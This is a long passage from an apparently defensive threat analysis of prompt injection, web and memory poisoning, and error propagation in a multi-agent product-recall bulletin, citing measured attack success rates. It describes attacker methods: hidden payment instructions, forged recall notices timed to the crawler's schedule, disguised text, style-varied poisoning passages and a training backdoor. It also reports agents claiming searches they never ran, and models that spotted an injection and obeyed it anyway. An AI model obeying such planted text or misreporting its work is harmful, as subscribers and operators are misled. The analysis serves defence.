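Across their whole collection, more than half of the instructions were meant to make AI systems produce corrupted output, such as strings of random numbers. Only 13 of the 15,387 were meant to extract data. Several thousand were defensive, for example telling AI systems not to reuse an article or a personal profile. Even these can make the bulletin omit a recall, if a news site tells AI systems to stop reading and the Extractor obeys. An operator who wants to respect such a request should remove the site from the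 source list and find the recall elsewhere.

Security companies' reports sound more alarming. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten pages that the security firm Forcepoint found in April 2026 by searching for four common phrases. They include attempts to steal keys, delete files and take payments. Forcepoint searched live sites but did not say how many, so the ten cases can't show how common injections are. The search would also miss any injection worded differently.

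Several of the ten look like jokes. One page has an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another has one to insert the word "cows" repeatedly. The instruction on a third page is to send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani takes the exact amount as a sign that the attacker meant it to work, but it could just as easily be someone trying their luck. Unit 42 had already reported the same site in March, so adding up the companies' findings would count some cases twice. Sewani calls a hidden redirect one of the most widely deployed patterns on the web, but Khodayari and colleagues found what looks like the same instruction on 359 pages, all belonging to one host.

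Unit 42 drew on telemetry from its company's security products. It reports shares of its detections rather than a rate per page, so its figures, like Forcepoint's, don't show how common the problem is. Of the detected cases, 28.6% aimed only to produce irrelevant output, and 14.2% aimed to destroy data. The page with 24 injection attempts is the closest match to the bulletin's situation. It advertised military-style glasses at a fake discount and contained hidden text instructing an automated ad reviewer to approve the ad. Like the Extractor, such a reviewer reads strangers' pages and makes decisions without a user present. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack worked on a deployed ad reviewer.

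Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes two campaigns. In one, the attackers built a site with fake documentation for a software package and filled it with keywords to make it rank highly in searches. They used hidden text and structured data to instruct AI agents to buy a $3 licence. They also ran ten code repositories that linked to similar sites, including a shop for running shoes that Unit 42 had reported separately. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* noted in April that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. By July, at least one attacker had a group of related sites, though the instructions were still fairly simple.

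Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and 4 paid for the licence. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, so it is unclear whether any real agent paid. Zscaler investigated particular campaigns and doesn't report how many pages it searched, so its findings don't show how often an ordinary crawler would encounter such an attack.

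The other campaign imitated DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and presented the copy as the official address. No model treated the copy as official when Zscaler also supplied the real site. GPT-5.4 did when it was given other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it was given only the copy. If the bulletin's Extractor reads one page at a time, it would also see a fake page with nothing to compare it to. Giving it the regulators' real web addresses would take very little work.

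### How often the bulletin would meet one

If each page has the same chance p of containing an injection, and the pages are independent of each other, the chance of meeting at least one among n pages is

1 − (1 − p)^n

As an illustration, if p is 0.0001, or one page in 10,000, and the Collector fetches 200 pages a day, the chance of at least one encounter on any given morning is 1 − 0.9999^200, or about 2%. Over a year it fetches 73,000 pages, so the expected number of encounters is 73,000 × 0.0001 = 7.3, and the chance of at least one is above 99.9%.

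That value of p is about twelve times the measured minimum of 8 pages per million. With the measured figure, the bulletin's pipeline would encounter an injection about 0.6 times a year, with about a 44% chance of at least one in a year. If models obey 3.9% of the injections they encounter, the expected number of successful injections is about 0.02 a year, or one every 44 years. This is a rough minimum, because the search missed some injections and the compliance rate could differ for another model or task.

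The pages aren't really independent, though. The Collector goes back to the same sites every day, and injections tend to stay where they are. Khodayari and colleagues found that 66% of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already had an injection then. The affected pages also belonged to just 285 hosts.

Suppose the Collector reads the same 200 unchanged pages every day for a year. With p = 0.0001, the chance that the list contains an injection is 2% for the whole year, the same as for a single day. But if the list does contain one, the Collector reads it 365 times. The average is 7.3 encounters a year, as in the independent version, but instead of occasional encounters the operator has either none or one every day. The bulletin falls between these two cases because it gathers new pages from familiar sites. Checking each source carefully before adding it to the list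 would therefore help more than the independent version of the calculation suggests.

All of this assumes that the people writing injections don't know about the bulletin. An attacker who does can post in a thread that the Collector reads every morning, and the rate of injections across the rest of the web no longer matters. Zscaler's attackers did something similar by targeting particular searches. The seller of the military glasses had an even easier job, since an ad reviewer has to read the advertisement. The maker of a recalled product is in nearly the same position, because the bulletin can hardly leave out the maker's own recall notice.

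In a targeted attack, the pipeline will almost certainly retrieve the attacker's content. The main uncertainty is whether the model follows the hidden instructions, and the attacker can try again every morning.

### Working without a user

An assistant with a user can ask the user before it does anything unusual. According to a reader's comment on Schneier (2025), *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, Google's 2025 defences against injection had five layers. Two of them, asking the user to confirm an action and notifying the user of a threat, have no equivalent in the bulletin. An assistant's actions can also be compared with the user's request. If somebody asks for a summary of an article and the assistant tries to make a payment, the mismatch is obvious. The Extractor has only the operator's standing instructions, which are the same whether the notice it is reading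 is genuine or fraudulent.

On the other hand, the bulletin's task never changes, which makes odd behaviour easier to define. A personal assistant might have a good reason to write a poem or send money, but the Extractor never does. Every record it produces should have seven fields, and a simple program can check that the date field contains a date and that the maker appears on a list of known makers. These checks would catch most injections that ask for random numbers, which are among the most common on the open web. They would not catch a well-formed record with a fraudulent link in the remedy field, or a recall that the Extractor left out.

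Models also notice some injections by themselves. In the tests by Khodayari and colleagues, closed-source models pointed out the injected instruction in 25.1% of runs. In six cases across all the models, a model recognised the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. A person reading the summary could act on such a warning, but the bulletin has no field for it, so the warning would either break the record's format or be lost. The operator could add an eighth field for suspicious text and have the software hold back any page where the Extractor fills it in.

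### Filters and training

A filter examines text before the model reads it and removes or holds anything that looks like an attack. The simplest kind searches for known phrases, which is useful because only 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected.

Harmless pages can also contain these phrases. Of the 27,860 phrase matches in Common Crawl, only 12,075 were real injections, and Google and Sewani both got false matches from articles that explain prompt injection. The bulletin's sources don't often discuss AI security, but they could still trigger the filter. A regulator correcting an earlier notice might tell owners to disregard previous instructions and stop using the heater altogether. If the filter deleted that page, the bulletin would miss the more serious warning. Holding the page for a member of staff to check would be safer, even if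 they only looked at it later in the day.

Phrase filters also miss disguised text. Unit 42 found attackers swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, inserting invisible characters, splitting a sentence across several parts of a page and repeating a command in other languages. A filter that uses a language model can recognise some of these disguises. Khodayari and colleagues ruled out model-based detection because it would have cost too much for a billion pages, but cost is much less of an obstacle for 200 pages.

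Another option is to remove any text that a human visitor couldn't see. It is hard to say how well this would work, because the two best samples differ. Invisible text made up about 87% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, whereas the most common method in Unit 42's telemetry, at 37.8%, was plain visible text. The difference probably comes from how each team searched. The fraudster in the forum thread could also write the instruction in visible text, since few people read to the end of a long thread.

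Developers train the model on examples of attacks and teach it to rank the operator's instructions above anything in a document. They often combine this training with a prompt that marks outside text as untrusted, a technique called spotlighting. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside hardened prompts and detection filters.

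Models' measured resistance to prompt injection improved a lot between late 2025 and the middle of 2026. Many of the measurements come from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack in Gray Swan's benchmark got past that model 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. By July 2026, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also within 15 attempts.

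Safeguards outside the model can also make attacks much less likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Safeguards helped much less in an earlier test of Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. But VentureBeat also reports that the same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

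These percentages aren't directly comparable, because each test used its own attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded only 0.5% of the time there, compared with 4.7% in the benchmark. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the competition, succeeded 8.5% of the time.

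None of the tests measures the Extractor's job either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that attackers in Gray Swan's recurring competition try to cause irreversible harm, such as leaked data, destroyed files or unwanted payments. The Extractor can't do any of these directly, but it can change one digit of a model number. That would do real damage in a recall bulletin but probably wouldn't count as a success in the competition. The Extractor's narrow task looks more like the coding environment where Opus 4.6 resisted the attacks, but the operator would have to test whether the Extractor resists them too, using their own injected recall notices.

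Repeated attempts are also less independent than the exposure formula assumes. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol worked 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent with that same chance, at least one of 15 would succeed 1 − 0.969^15 = 38% of the time, but the measured figure is 20.0%. This is probably because some scenarios resist almost every attempt while others are easy to exploit. An attacker who succeeds can therefore probably use the same weakness again the next day, though continuing may be futile for one who has failed for a week.

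Filters and training both do worse against attackers who can see what failed and adjust. When Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques, the attacks succeeded 1% of the time, which PYMNTS describes as a meaningful risk. Schneier thinks that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

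The easiest improvement for the bulletin's operator may be to run the Extractor on a more capable model. A cheaper model would save money, because the Extractor reads 200 pages a day and the provider charges by the amount of text. But the Extractor also reads everything strangers write, and less capable models tend to be easier to fool. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable version of Sol, succeeded within 15 attempts in 43.9% of cases, more than twice as often as attacks on Sol.

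## False content, poisoned stores and the model's own errors

Suppose a pushchair maker wants to use the recall bulletin to hurt a rival. Someone at the company writes a false notice saying that the rival has recalled a pushchair because its brakes fail, and posts it in a forum that the Collector reads. The notice contains no hidden text and no instructions. It looks like an ordinary recall notice, except that the forger forgot the model number.

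This forged notice can put false statements into the bulletin in three ways. The Extractor can copy the claim accurately, so that the bulletin reports a recall that never happened. The Analyst can save the record, and later bulletins can repeat the claim long after the forum has deleted the post. The Extractor can also fill the empty model-number field with a plausible but invented number, so that the bulletin names a specific pushchair model that the notice didn't mention.

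A model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still do all of this. It would correctly treat the notice as data, but the data would be false. The saved record would contain no instructions either, and the invented model number wouldn't come from the page.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between false instructions and false facts. The researchers gave 13 models search results containing fake pages that promoted a product or service. In one version, they hid text in a page's code, either as an order to the model or as a statement of fact. On Gemini 3 Flash, the hidden orders worked 2.3% of the time, while false "facts" hidden in the same places worked 18.2% of the time. Most of the other models resisted both, and the averages were 0.3% and 2.4%. But where a model did fail, its resistance to orders gave it little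 protection against false evidence.

### Getting a false page into the bulletin

The attacker first needs the pipeline to read the page. If a system finds its material by searching, a page that closely resembles the query can enter the top results and push out genuine evidence, as *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) explains. It is often easier to write on a page that the system already reads. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that search the web many times and then write a report. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, pages written by ordinary users, such as Reddit threads, made up 17–23% of the addresses that three open systems retrieved, and the same few pages kept coming back. The researchers measure this with a page's recurrence:

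recurrence of a page = questions for which the agent retrieves it ÷ all questions on the topic

Without knowing what anyone will ask, an attacker can run searches on a topic, pick an editable page with high recurrence and add a sentence to it. This is even easier with the bulletin because the Collector works from a fixed list, so a listed forum thread has a recurrence of 1. If the bulletin names its sources, an attacker can compile most of the list by subscribing.

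A false page also works better when it looks credible. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave research agents 100 tasks, placed false documents among the material the agents could find, and counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusion. Documents styled as academic papers succeeded 61.0% of the time, and those styled as social media posts 37.5%. Attributing a document to a prestigious institution instead of an obscure one raised the rate from 46.2% to 61.0%. A forged recall notice laid out like a regulator's would probably have a similar advantage over a forum complaint, though the experiment didn't test this.

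Copies of a false claim on several sites can look like independent confirmation. Chen, Ren and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Flash, using fake pages that appeared to come from an institution, a news site and a forum. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made almost no difference, so the apparent variety of sources seems to have persuaded the model.

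Extra documents had a much smaller effect on the open-source agents tested by Zhu and colleagues, where adoption of the false conclusion rose only from 54.7% with one document to 61.0% with three. But in Gemini Deep Research, which they also tested, adoption doubled from 27% to 54%. Both large effects occurred in Google's systems, so the number of sources may affect some models more than others.

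A known schedule also helps the attacker. Someone who runs a page on the Collector's list can learn from the server's log when the Collector visits, then post the forged notice at 04:55, when the forum's moderators are probably asleep and nobody at the rival company is available to deny it. A moderator who deletes the post at 08:00 is too late to keep it out of that day's bulletin.

Timing within a run also matters. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, false documents led agents to false conclusions 40.5% of the time when they were available from the start, and 85.5% of the time when they arrived just before the final report. Agents that see a false document early probably have a chance to find better sources as they continue their research. The bulletin does no further research after fetching a page, so every page it fetches is like one of those late documents. The operator could have the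 Collector read forums at a random hour on the previous day and again at 05:00, and pass on only the posts it finds both times. That would delay genuine leads from forums by up to a day, but notices from regulators could still go straight through.

### How often planted content works

Many systems search a collection of documents and give the model the best matches, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The bulletin includes a small version of this if the Analyst looks up past records by similarity. To poison such a system, an attacker has to succeed twice:

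chance of success = chance that the search returns the planted text × chance that the model then believes it

In PoisonedRAG, the 2024 study usually cited on poisoned stores, as few as five malicious passages in a collection of millions produced the attacker's answer to 90% of targeted questions, according to ByteByteGo's *LLM Security Basics*. Schneider notes in *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything?* that this result applies to plain similarity search. Many companies combine search methods and re-sort the results, which weakens the attack without eliminating it.

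The result is less surprising than the size of the collection makes it sound, because the model reads only the few passages that the search returns. Size did have some effect in one test. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that its 3,452 planted documents worked less well as the collection grew and more genuine documents competed with them. The Analyst's store is vulnerable because it may hold no genuine record about the rival's pushchair to compete with a planted one.

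More recent experiments cover the live web as well as fixed collections. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) alters passages after the system has retrieved them, which is roughly what happens when an attacker gains control of a source the pipeline trusts.

| Experiment | What the attacker adds or changes | What the system draws on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, as reported by ByteByteGo | 5 passages | Millions of passages | 90% of targeted questions |
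| Zhang and colleagues | 13 words on one web page | Web search | Text retrieved in 57–76% of runs; success in 38–51% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 document | Search results | 54.7% of reports |
| Chen, Ren and colleagues | 1 to 3 of 10 search results | Saved Google results | 0% to 31.4%, depending on the model |
| *In RAG We Trust?* | 1, 2 or 3 retrieved passages | Passages already retrieved | 35.7%, 54.0% and 72.0% |

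Zhang and colleagues describe the 38–51% figure in two different ways. Their abstract presents it as the share of all reports that cite the planted text. Their introduction describes it as the share that mention the attacker's product, counting only runs in which the planted text reached the agent. If the introduction is right, the rate across all runs lies between 0.57 × 0.38 = 22% and 0.76 × 0.51 = 39%.

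In two of the other experiments, the researchers made sure that the false text was among the results, so their rates measure only how often the model accepted it. That rate is the more useful one for a fixed list of sources, because the Collector will almost certainly fetch the page. The bulletin's own rate could well be higher, because the models in these experiments compared a false page with genuine ones before recommending something or drawing a conclusion, whereas the Extractor may turn each page into a record without comparing it with any other.

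The choice of model makes a large difference. In tests by Chen, Ren and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the attacker's product, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases. Even unsuccessful attacks could have some influence. When the researchers combined a fake authority with pages citing it, 15.0% of the answers that didn't endorse the product moved noticeably towards the attacker's position.

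People already seem to do this outside the laboratory. After press coverage of Zhang and colleagues' work, the people running a medical supplements forum realised it was under attack and changed its moderation. The researchers then simulated the attack with 460 questions about supplements. When they altered one page, agents recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of reports.

### One bad record in the store

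Planted content affects the bulletin for as long as the page is up, and can still affect it after the page comes down if the Analyst has saved a record from it. In memory poisoning, false or malicious content enters a store that agents read in later runs, and any of those runs can use it until somebody finds and removes it. In OWASP's example, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until the agent's memory lists chartered flights as free.

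The forged pushchair notice would make later bulletins repeat a false recall, but a poisoned store can also suppress a real one. Suppose the maker of a dangerous heater publishes its own notice a week before the regulator's, describing the fault as minor and the recall as complete. The Analyst saves it. When the regulator's notice arrives, the Analyst finds an existing record with the same maker and model number and may label the recall as repeated. If the Writer omits repeated recalls, subscribers never see the regulator's warning. The Checker won't flag the omission, because the draft matches the records.

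A bad record can stay in the store for a long time. If the store holds 5,000 records and a member of staff checks 20 at random each day, the chance of picking the bad one on any given day is 20 ÷ 5,000 = 0.4%, so reaching it takes 250 days on average. Even then, the check catches the error only if the person compares the record with something other than the page it came from.

Experiments have covered memory attacks better than this kind of slow damage. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had tested attacks and released materials. Memory was among the most common targets, but most tests used a single agent, and few covered threats that persist or develop over a long period. The researchers caution that this describes their selection, not the whole field. Still, results from tests of a chatbot's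 memory may not apply to a store that a pipeline has added to every morning for two years.

### Poisoned training data and faulty similarity searches

People often confuse memory poisoning with training-data poisoning, in which an attacker changes the model itself by planting material in the texts a developer trains it on. ByteByteGo describes a 2025 study in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when they encountered a trigger phrase, and the researchers thought it unlikely to pose a significant risk in the most advanced models.

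The bulletin's operator can repair a poisoned store by deleting the false record and anything the Analyst derived from it. If the model learned something false in training, the operator can't delete it and would have to switch models or wait for the provider to fix it.

A third problem is weaknesses in embeddings, the lists of numbers that the similarity search compares. Notices about two heaters whose model numbers differ by one digit will have very similar embeddings, so the Analyst could retrieve the wrong heater's record and merge the two heaters' records, even if every record in the store is correct. An attacker can exploit this similarity by writing a false record that resembles the one the Analyst is likely to look for.

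SC Media lists other embedding weaknesses, such as reconstructing the original text from its embedding and leaks between customers who share a database. These matter less here because the store holds mostly public information, and exact matching on maker and model number avoids most embedding problems.

### Errors without an attacker

Models also make mistakes when every source is genuine and nobody is attacking. They may invent a product's model number, attach one product's remedy to another, or drop the sentence limiting a recall to certain batches. OWASP's incident data put misinformation near the top, but they count reported incidents. To judge the risk to the bulletin, its operator needs to know the model's error rate per notice.

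The unattacked runs in the poisoning experiments give a partial answer. Without planted documents, the agents tested by Zhu and colleagues reached the false conclusion in 0% of reports. But the researchers checked for only one particular false conclusion per task, so an agent could have invented something else without it being counted. The 418 cases in *In RAG We Trust?* where the software found nothing to alter had a failure rate of 0.4%, but this covers only questions the model had answered correctly from clean text. Both figures exclude most of the mistakes the Extractor could make.

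Declining to answer was much more common, at 31.3% of the same unaltered cases. In the bulletin, that would mean a missing recall. Excessive suspicion can have the same effect. Chen, Ren and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real piece of software, with no attack under way. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted every attack in the main test, wrongly rejected the software or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that the model least likely to believe a forged recall might also reject a genuine one from an unfamiliar manufacturer.

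The operator can measure the Extractor's error rate by having someone label a few hundred real notices by hand and comparing those labels with the Extractor's output. Even if the Extractor makes no mistakes on 300 notices, its true error rate could be as high as 1% (at the 95% confidence level). With 20 recalls a day, a 1% error rate would put at least one wrong record into 1 − 0.99^20 = 18% of bulletins, or more than one bulletin a week. The operator should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model, and count missing records as well as wrong ones.

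These mistakes belong in the threat model because a wrong number does the same harm whether the model produced it or a competitor planted it. Treating them only as a quality problem makes sense when an expert reads each answer and can question it, but the bulletin's subscribers receive finished text and can't ask the Writer where a number came from. If the number is wrong, the owner of a dangerous heater may check the label, see a different number and carry on using it. Later agents can also amplify the error, and the Collector may fetch it again from a site that copied the bulletin.

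The model may not be a good judge of its own work either. Chen, Ren and colleagues asked models to rate the credibility of their own answers about consumer technology after successful attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models rated their answers 0.609 on average, while a separate model that wasn't told about the attack rated the same answers 0.297. If the Checker runs on the same model as the Writer, it may also overrate the Writer's work.

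### Recording where each claim came from

A provenance record shows where a piece of information came from and what happened to it afterwards. For the bulletin, each stored record should include the page's address, the fetch time, a copy of the text and the exact passage supporting each field. If a forum turns out to be unreliable, the operator can find and remove everything that came from it. Schneider includes provenance tags for stored memory in his checklist for reviewing agents.

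The saved passage also lets ordinary software check whether the model number in the record appears in the page's text, and hold the record back if it doesn't. This would catch the number that the Extractor made up for the forged pushchair notice, but not a real number attached to the wrong product or any claim that the forger wrote.

Provenance doesn't show whether a page is true, and a link to the source may mislead the person who checks it. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) explains that an attacker can recognise an agent's web requests and show the false version of a page only to the agent. Someone who opens the link later sees a harmless page and may conclude that the Extractor made a mistake, so the saved copy of the text matters more than the address.

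People miss many planted documents even when they read them. In the *SilentRetrieval* study, ten annotators with research experience in language technology read 150 of the attack's planted documents and flagged 14.7% as suspicious. They flagged 56.7% of the documents from PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack, so newer attacks seem to be harder to spot.

### Ranking sources and asking for a second one

The operator can rank regulators above news sites and news sites above forums. Models already rank sources in a similar way, but they judge authority partly by how a page presents itself, which an attacker controls. In tests by Zhu and colleagues that used only made-up documents, Gemini Deep Research adopted false conclusions 54% of the time when they were attributed to prestigious institutions and 8% of the time when they were attributed to obscure ones. The ranking should therefore come from a list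 of web addresses that the operator has checked, and ordinary software should apply it.

A strict ranking of sources loses information. Owners may report burning heaters on a forum weeks before a regulator acts. Zhang and colleagues found that removing all user-written pages stopped their attack but made the reports worse. But this bulletin is supposed to list recalls, which must come from a manufacturer or an authority, so its operator can treat forums only as leads and have the Collector look for an official notice before the bulletin mentions a product. Ranking sources still won't catch an error in an official notice, such as a wrong model number.

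OWASP recommends checking information against several sources to limit the spread of invented facts. This works well when the sources are independent. Suppose each source is wrong about a given recall with probability p, and the second source has simply copied the first with probability c. Then the chance that both give the same false information is at most about

p × (c + (1 − c) × p)

With p = 1% and independent sources (c = 0), this is 0.01%, a hundredth of the figure for one source. If half of the second sources are copies (c = 0.5), it is about 0.5%, half the figure for one source. The second case is more realistic because news sites often rewrite the same press release.

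The rule can fail completely against a deliberate attack, because the attacker writes both sources. Software that looks for suspiciously similar texts doesn't solve this. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker writes each false passage in a different style and adds a passage that casts doubt on the evidence for the true answer. The researchers tested it against eight defences, on collections of about 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages. It matched or beat earlier attacks in most settings, with the largest gains against defences that look for clusters of similar passages or for contradictions.

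A better rule for the bulletin is to require one source that the attacker can't easily write to, such as the regulator's database or the manufacturer's website. The pushchair manufacturer's site would have exposed the forgery, but the heater maker's site would be weak evidence for its claim that its recall was complete. The operator should also exempt regulators' notices from any two-source rule, or the bulletin would omit genuine recalls that only one agency has published.

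Telling the model to check its sources helps less. Chen, Ren and colleagues put a warning based on OWASP's advice in three models' instructions, and the attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent verify each claim in the finished report, which reduced the share of reports containing the false conclusion from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. The second agent searched the same material as the first, including the false documents. The bulletin's operator could avoid this weakness by giving a verifying agent access only to the regulators' databases.

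### Letting stored records expire

An expiry date limits how long a false record can do damage. For example, each record could expire after 90 days unless the Collector confirms it again. For a store of 5,000 records, that takes about 56 checks a day, which is manageable for a pipeline that already fetches 200 pages.

It is safer to keep an expired record but mark it as unconfirmed, so that the Analyst can't use it to decide that a new notice is a repeat. Deleting the record would be a mistake, because a recall can matter for as long as people own the product, and the Analyst would label the old recall as new the next time a news site mentioned it.

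Confirmation can renew a false record or reject a genuine one. If the forged notice is still on the forum after 90 days and the Collector checks the same address, the false record stays for another 90 days. A genuine record may fail the check because the regulator has redesigned its website and moved the page. The Collector should therefore look for the recall in an official database instead of returning to the original page, and a person should review any record from a regulator that the Collector can no longer find.

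## How a compromise or an error passes from agent to agent

A forged notice or hidden instruction that gets past the Extractor still has to pass through the Analyst, the Writer and the Checker before the Publisher posts anything. Each of these three agents could catch it, but they have less information about the original page than the Extractor did, and some of them make a false claim look more reliable.

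### Why later agents trust earlier ones

Suppose someone writes on a forum that their cousin thinks a certain heater is under recall, though they aren't sure. The Extractor turns the post into a record with a maker, a hazard and a date. The claim looks much more believable by the time it reaches the Writer. The Extractor has rephrased it, and the record has no field for doubt. The only trace of the forum is a web address in the source field, which the Analyst may drop when it merges two records. The record also arrives through an internal channel, from an agent that the operator built.

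The Writer has no basis for rejecting any of this, because its instructions are to write up the merged list and it has no other information about the heater. It also couldn't do its job if it treated every record as suspect.

Agents can also trust instructions from other agents. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models that resisted a malicious instruction carried it out when another agent sent it. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a system of six agents and concluded that agents can't reliably tell injected instructions from genuine messages when both arrive as text through the same channel.

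### One instruction and one false fact

The table shows what happens to the fraudster's hidden instruction to give their link as the remedy, and to the pushchair maker's forged recall notice, if nobody stops them.

| Agent | Hidden instruction | Forged notice |
|---|---|---|
| Collector | Keeps it as part of the page | Keeps it |
| Extractor | Puts the link in the remedy field and drops the instruction | Strengthens it by giving it the same fields as a regulator's notice |
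| Analyst | Keeps the link and saves it to the store | Keeps it, or strengthens it by merging it with a copy from another site |
| Writer | Strengthens the link by presenting it as the way to get a refund | Strengthens it with a confident sentence |
| Checker | Keeps the link, because it matches the record | Keeps it, because it matches the record |
| Publisher | Strengthens the link by sending it out under the operator's name | Strengthens it in the same way |

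The Extractor drops the instruction and passes on only the link. After that, the two attacks look alike, because each is a false entry in a well-formed record, so a filter that searched for instructions between the Extractor and the Writer would find none.

An instruction is harder to deliver to a later agent. For example, text telling the Checker to approve a draft would have to survive in one of the record's fields and then in the draft. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) explains that agents summarise and paraphrase messages before forwarding them, which can make an instruction seem less authoritative or remove its details. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested five models with attacks that spread themselves between agents. On average, 23% of trials failed at the first stage, and instructions that relied on direct copying lost more of their meaning with each hop.

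Other instructions survive intact. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested a prompt that told agents to remember it and insert it into everything they wrote. In 72–80% of the documents that still carried the prompt, its copying instruction was unchanged word for word. Rewording was a secondary cause of failure. However, those agents wrote free text, while the bulletin's Extractor fills in seven short fields, which leaves an attacker much less room.

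The harm can also come several steps after the text enters. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) attacked the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with content that passed through files, memory and the work of sub-agents before it led to a harmful action. In one case the action came three steps after entry and the agent otherwise completed its task, so checking only whether the work was finished would have missed the attack.

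False content can become more common as it passes from agent to agent. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) measured how often injected content affected the output of four agents working in sequence. The share rose from 40% at the first stage to 75% at the last. The exact figures deserve some caution because they come from one older model, GPT-4o-mini, and Wang withdrew several of the paper's other statistical tests. But they count against the assumption that every extra agent filters out some of the false content.

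Omissions are even harder to catch. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs, with no attacker involved. Among failed runs with complete records of how the agents handled the fault, 76.2% of those where part of a message was missing gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When the final evidence never arrived, every failure gave an immediate sign.

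In one run, a message reached the verifier without three of the required pieces of evidence. The message was still readable, and the verifier accepted it. The final answer happened to be correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required the evidence. A bulletin pipeline would behave in much the same way. If the Extractor's whole file disappears, the Analyst has nothing to merge and the run stops. But if the file contains only 15 of the day's 20 recalls, the bulletin will omit five products even if every later agent does its job perfectly. The software can catch this by sending a count with each file and stopping when the numbers differ.

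### Attacks measured across whole pipelines

Bappy and colleagues began with 147 recorded runs, or traces, in which people had labelled 836 errors. They kept the 452 errors that an attacker could trigger on purpose, that recurred at the same point in several runs, and that affected later steps. They grouped these into four classes and assigned each class to a boundary that current systems fail to verify. A content boundary separates outside data from instructions, a delegation boundary separates the plan from what agents actually do, and an identity boundary separates the real agent from anything that answers in its place.

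They then built a pipeline of ten agents, including a reviewer, a critic and a validator, and attacked it on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

| Class | Boundary | Traces with the error | An example from the traces | Attack success in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection through retrieved content | Content | 102 | An agent reports the findings of a search it never ran | 61–72% |
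| Consensus poisoning | Delegation | 78 | An agent answers from memory and skips four planned searches | 79–83% |
| Plan hijacking | Delegation | 56 | An agent gives up after one failed search and guesses | 81–86% |
| Silent agent substitution | Identity | 77 | An agent repeats a failed call without checking what answers it | 76–78% |

The traces are weaker evidence of security problems than the names suggest. Bappy and colleagues call them production traces, but they come from agents working on two benchmarks, GAIA and SWE-Bench Lite, with no attacker. Their example of prompt injection is an agent making something up. The SWE-Bench runs used only one agent, so no other agent could have taken its place. Bappy and colleagues take the traces' perfect scores on the benchmark's own security rating as a sign that automated tools miss these weaknesses, but another explanation is that there was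 no attack to detect.

For the bulletin, the traces are more useful as a record of ordinary mistakes. An agent that wrongly claims to have run a search could also wrongly claim to have compared a draft with the records. The operator should therefore check the logs to confirm that the Checker opened the records, rather than rely on its approval message.

The attack test's results are more worrying. An injection counted as successful if it passed through at least two hand-offs without any agent flagging it, and injected content typically passed through four to six. After a successful attack, the pipeline rarely recovered the right answer, despite its three reviewing agents. The highest recovery rate was 22%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under agent substitution. Recovery from prompt injection was below 10% on every model.

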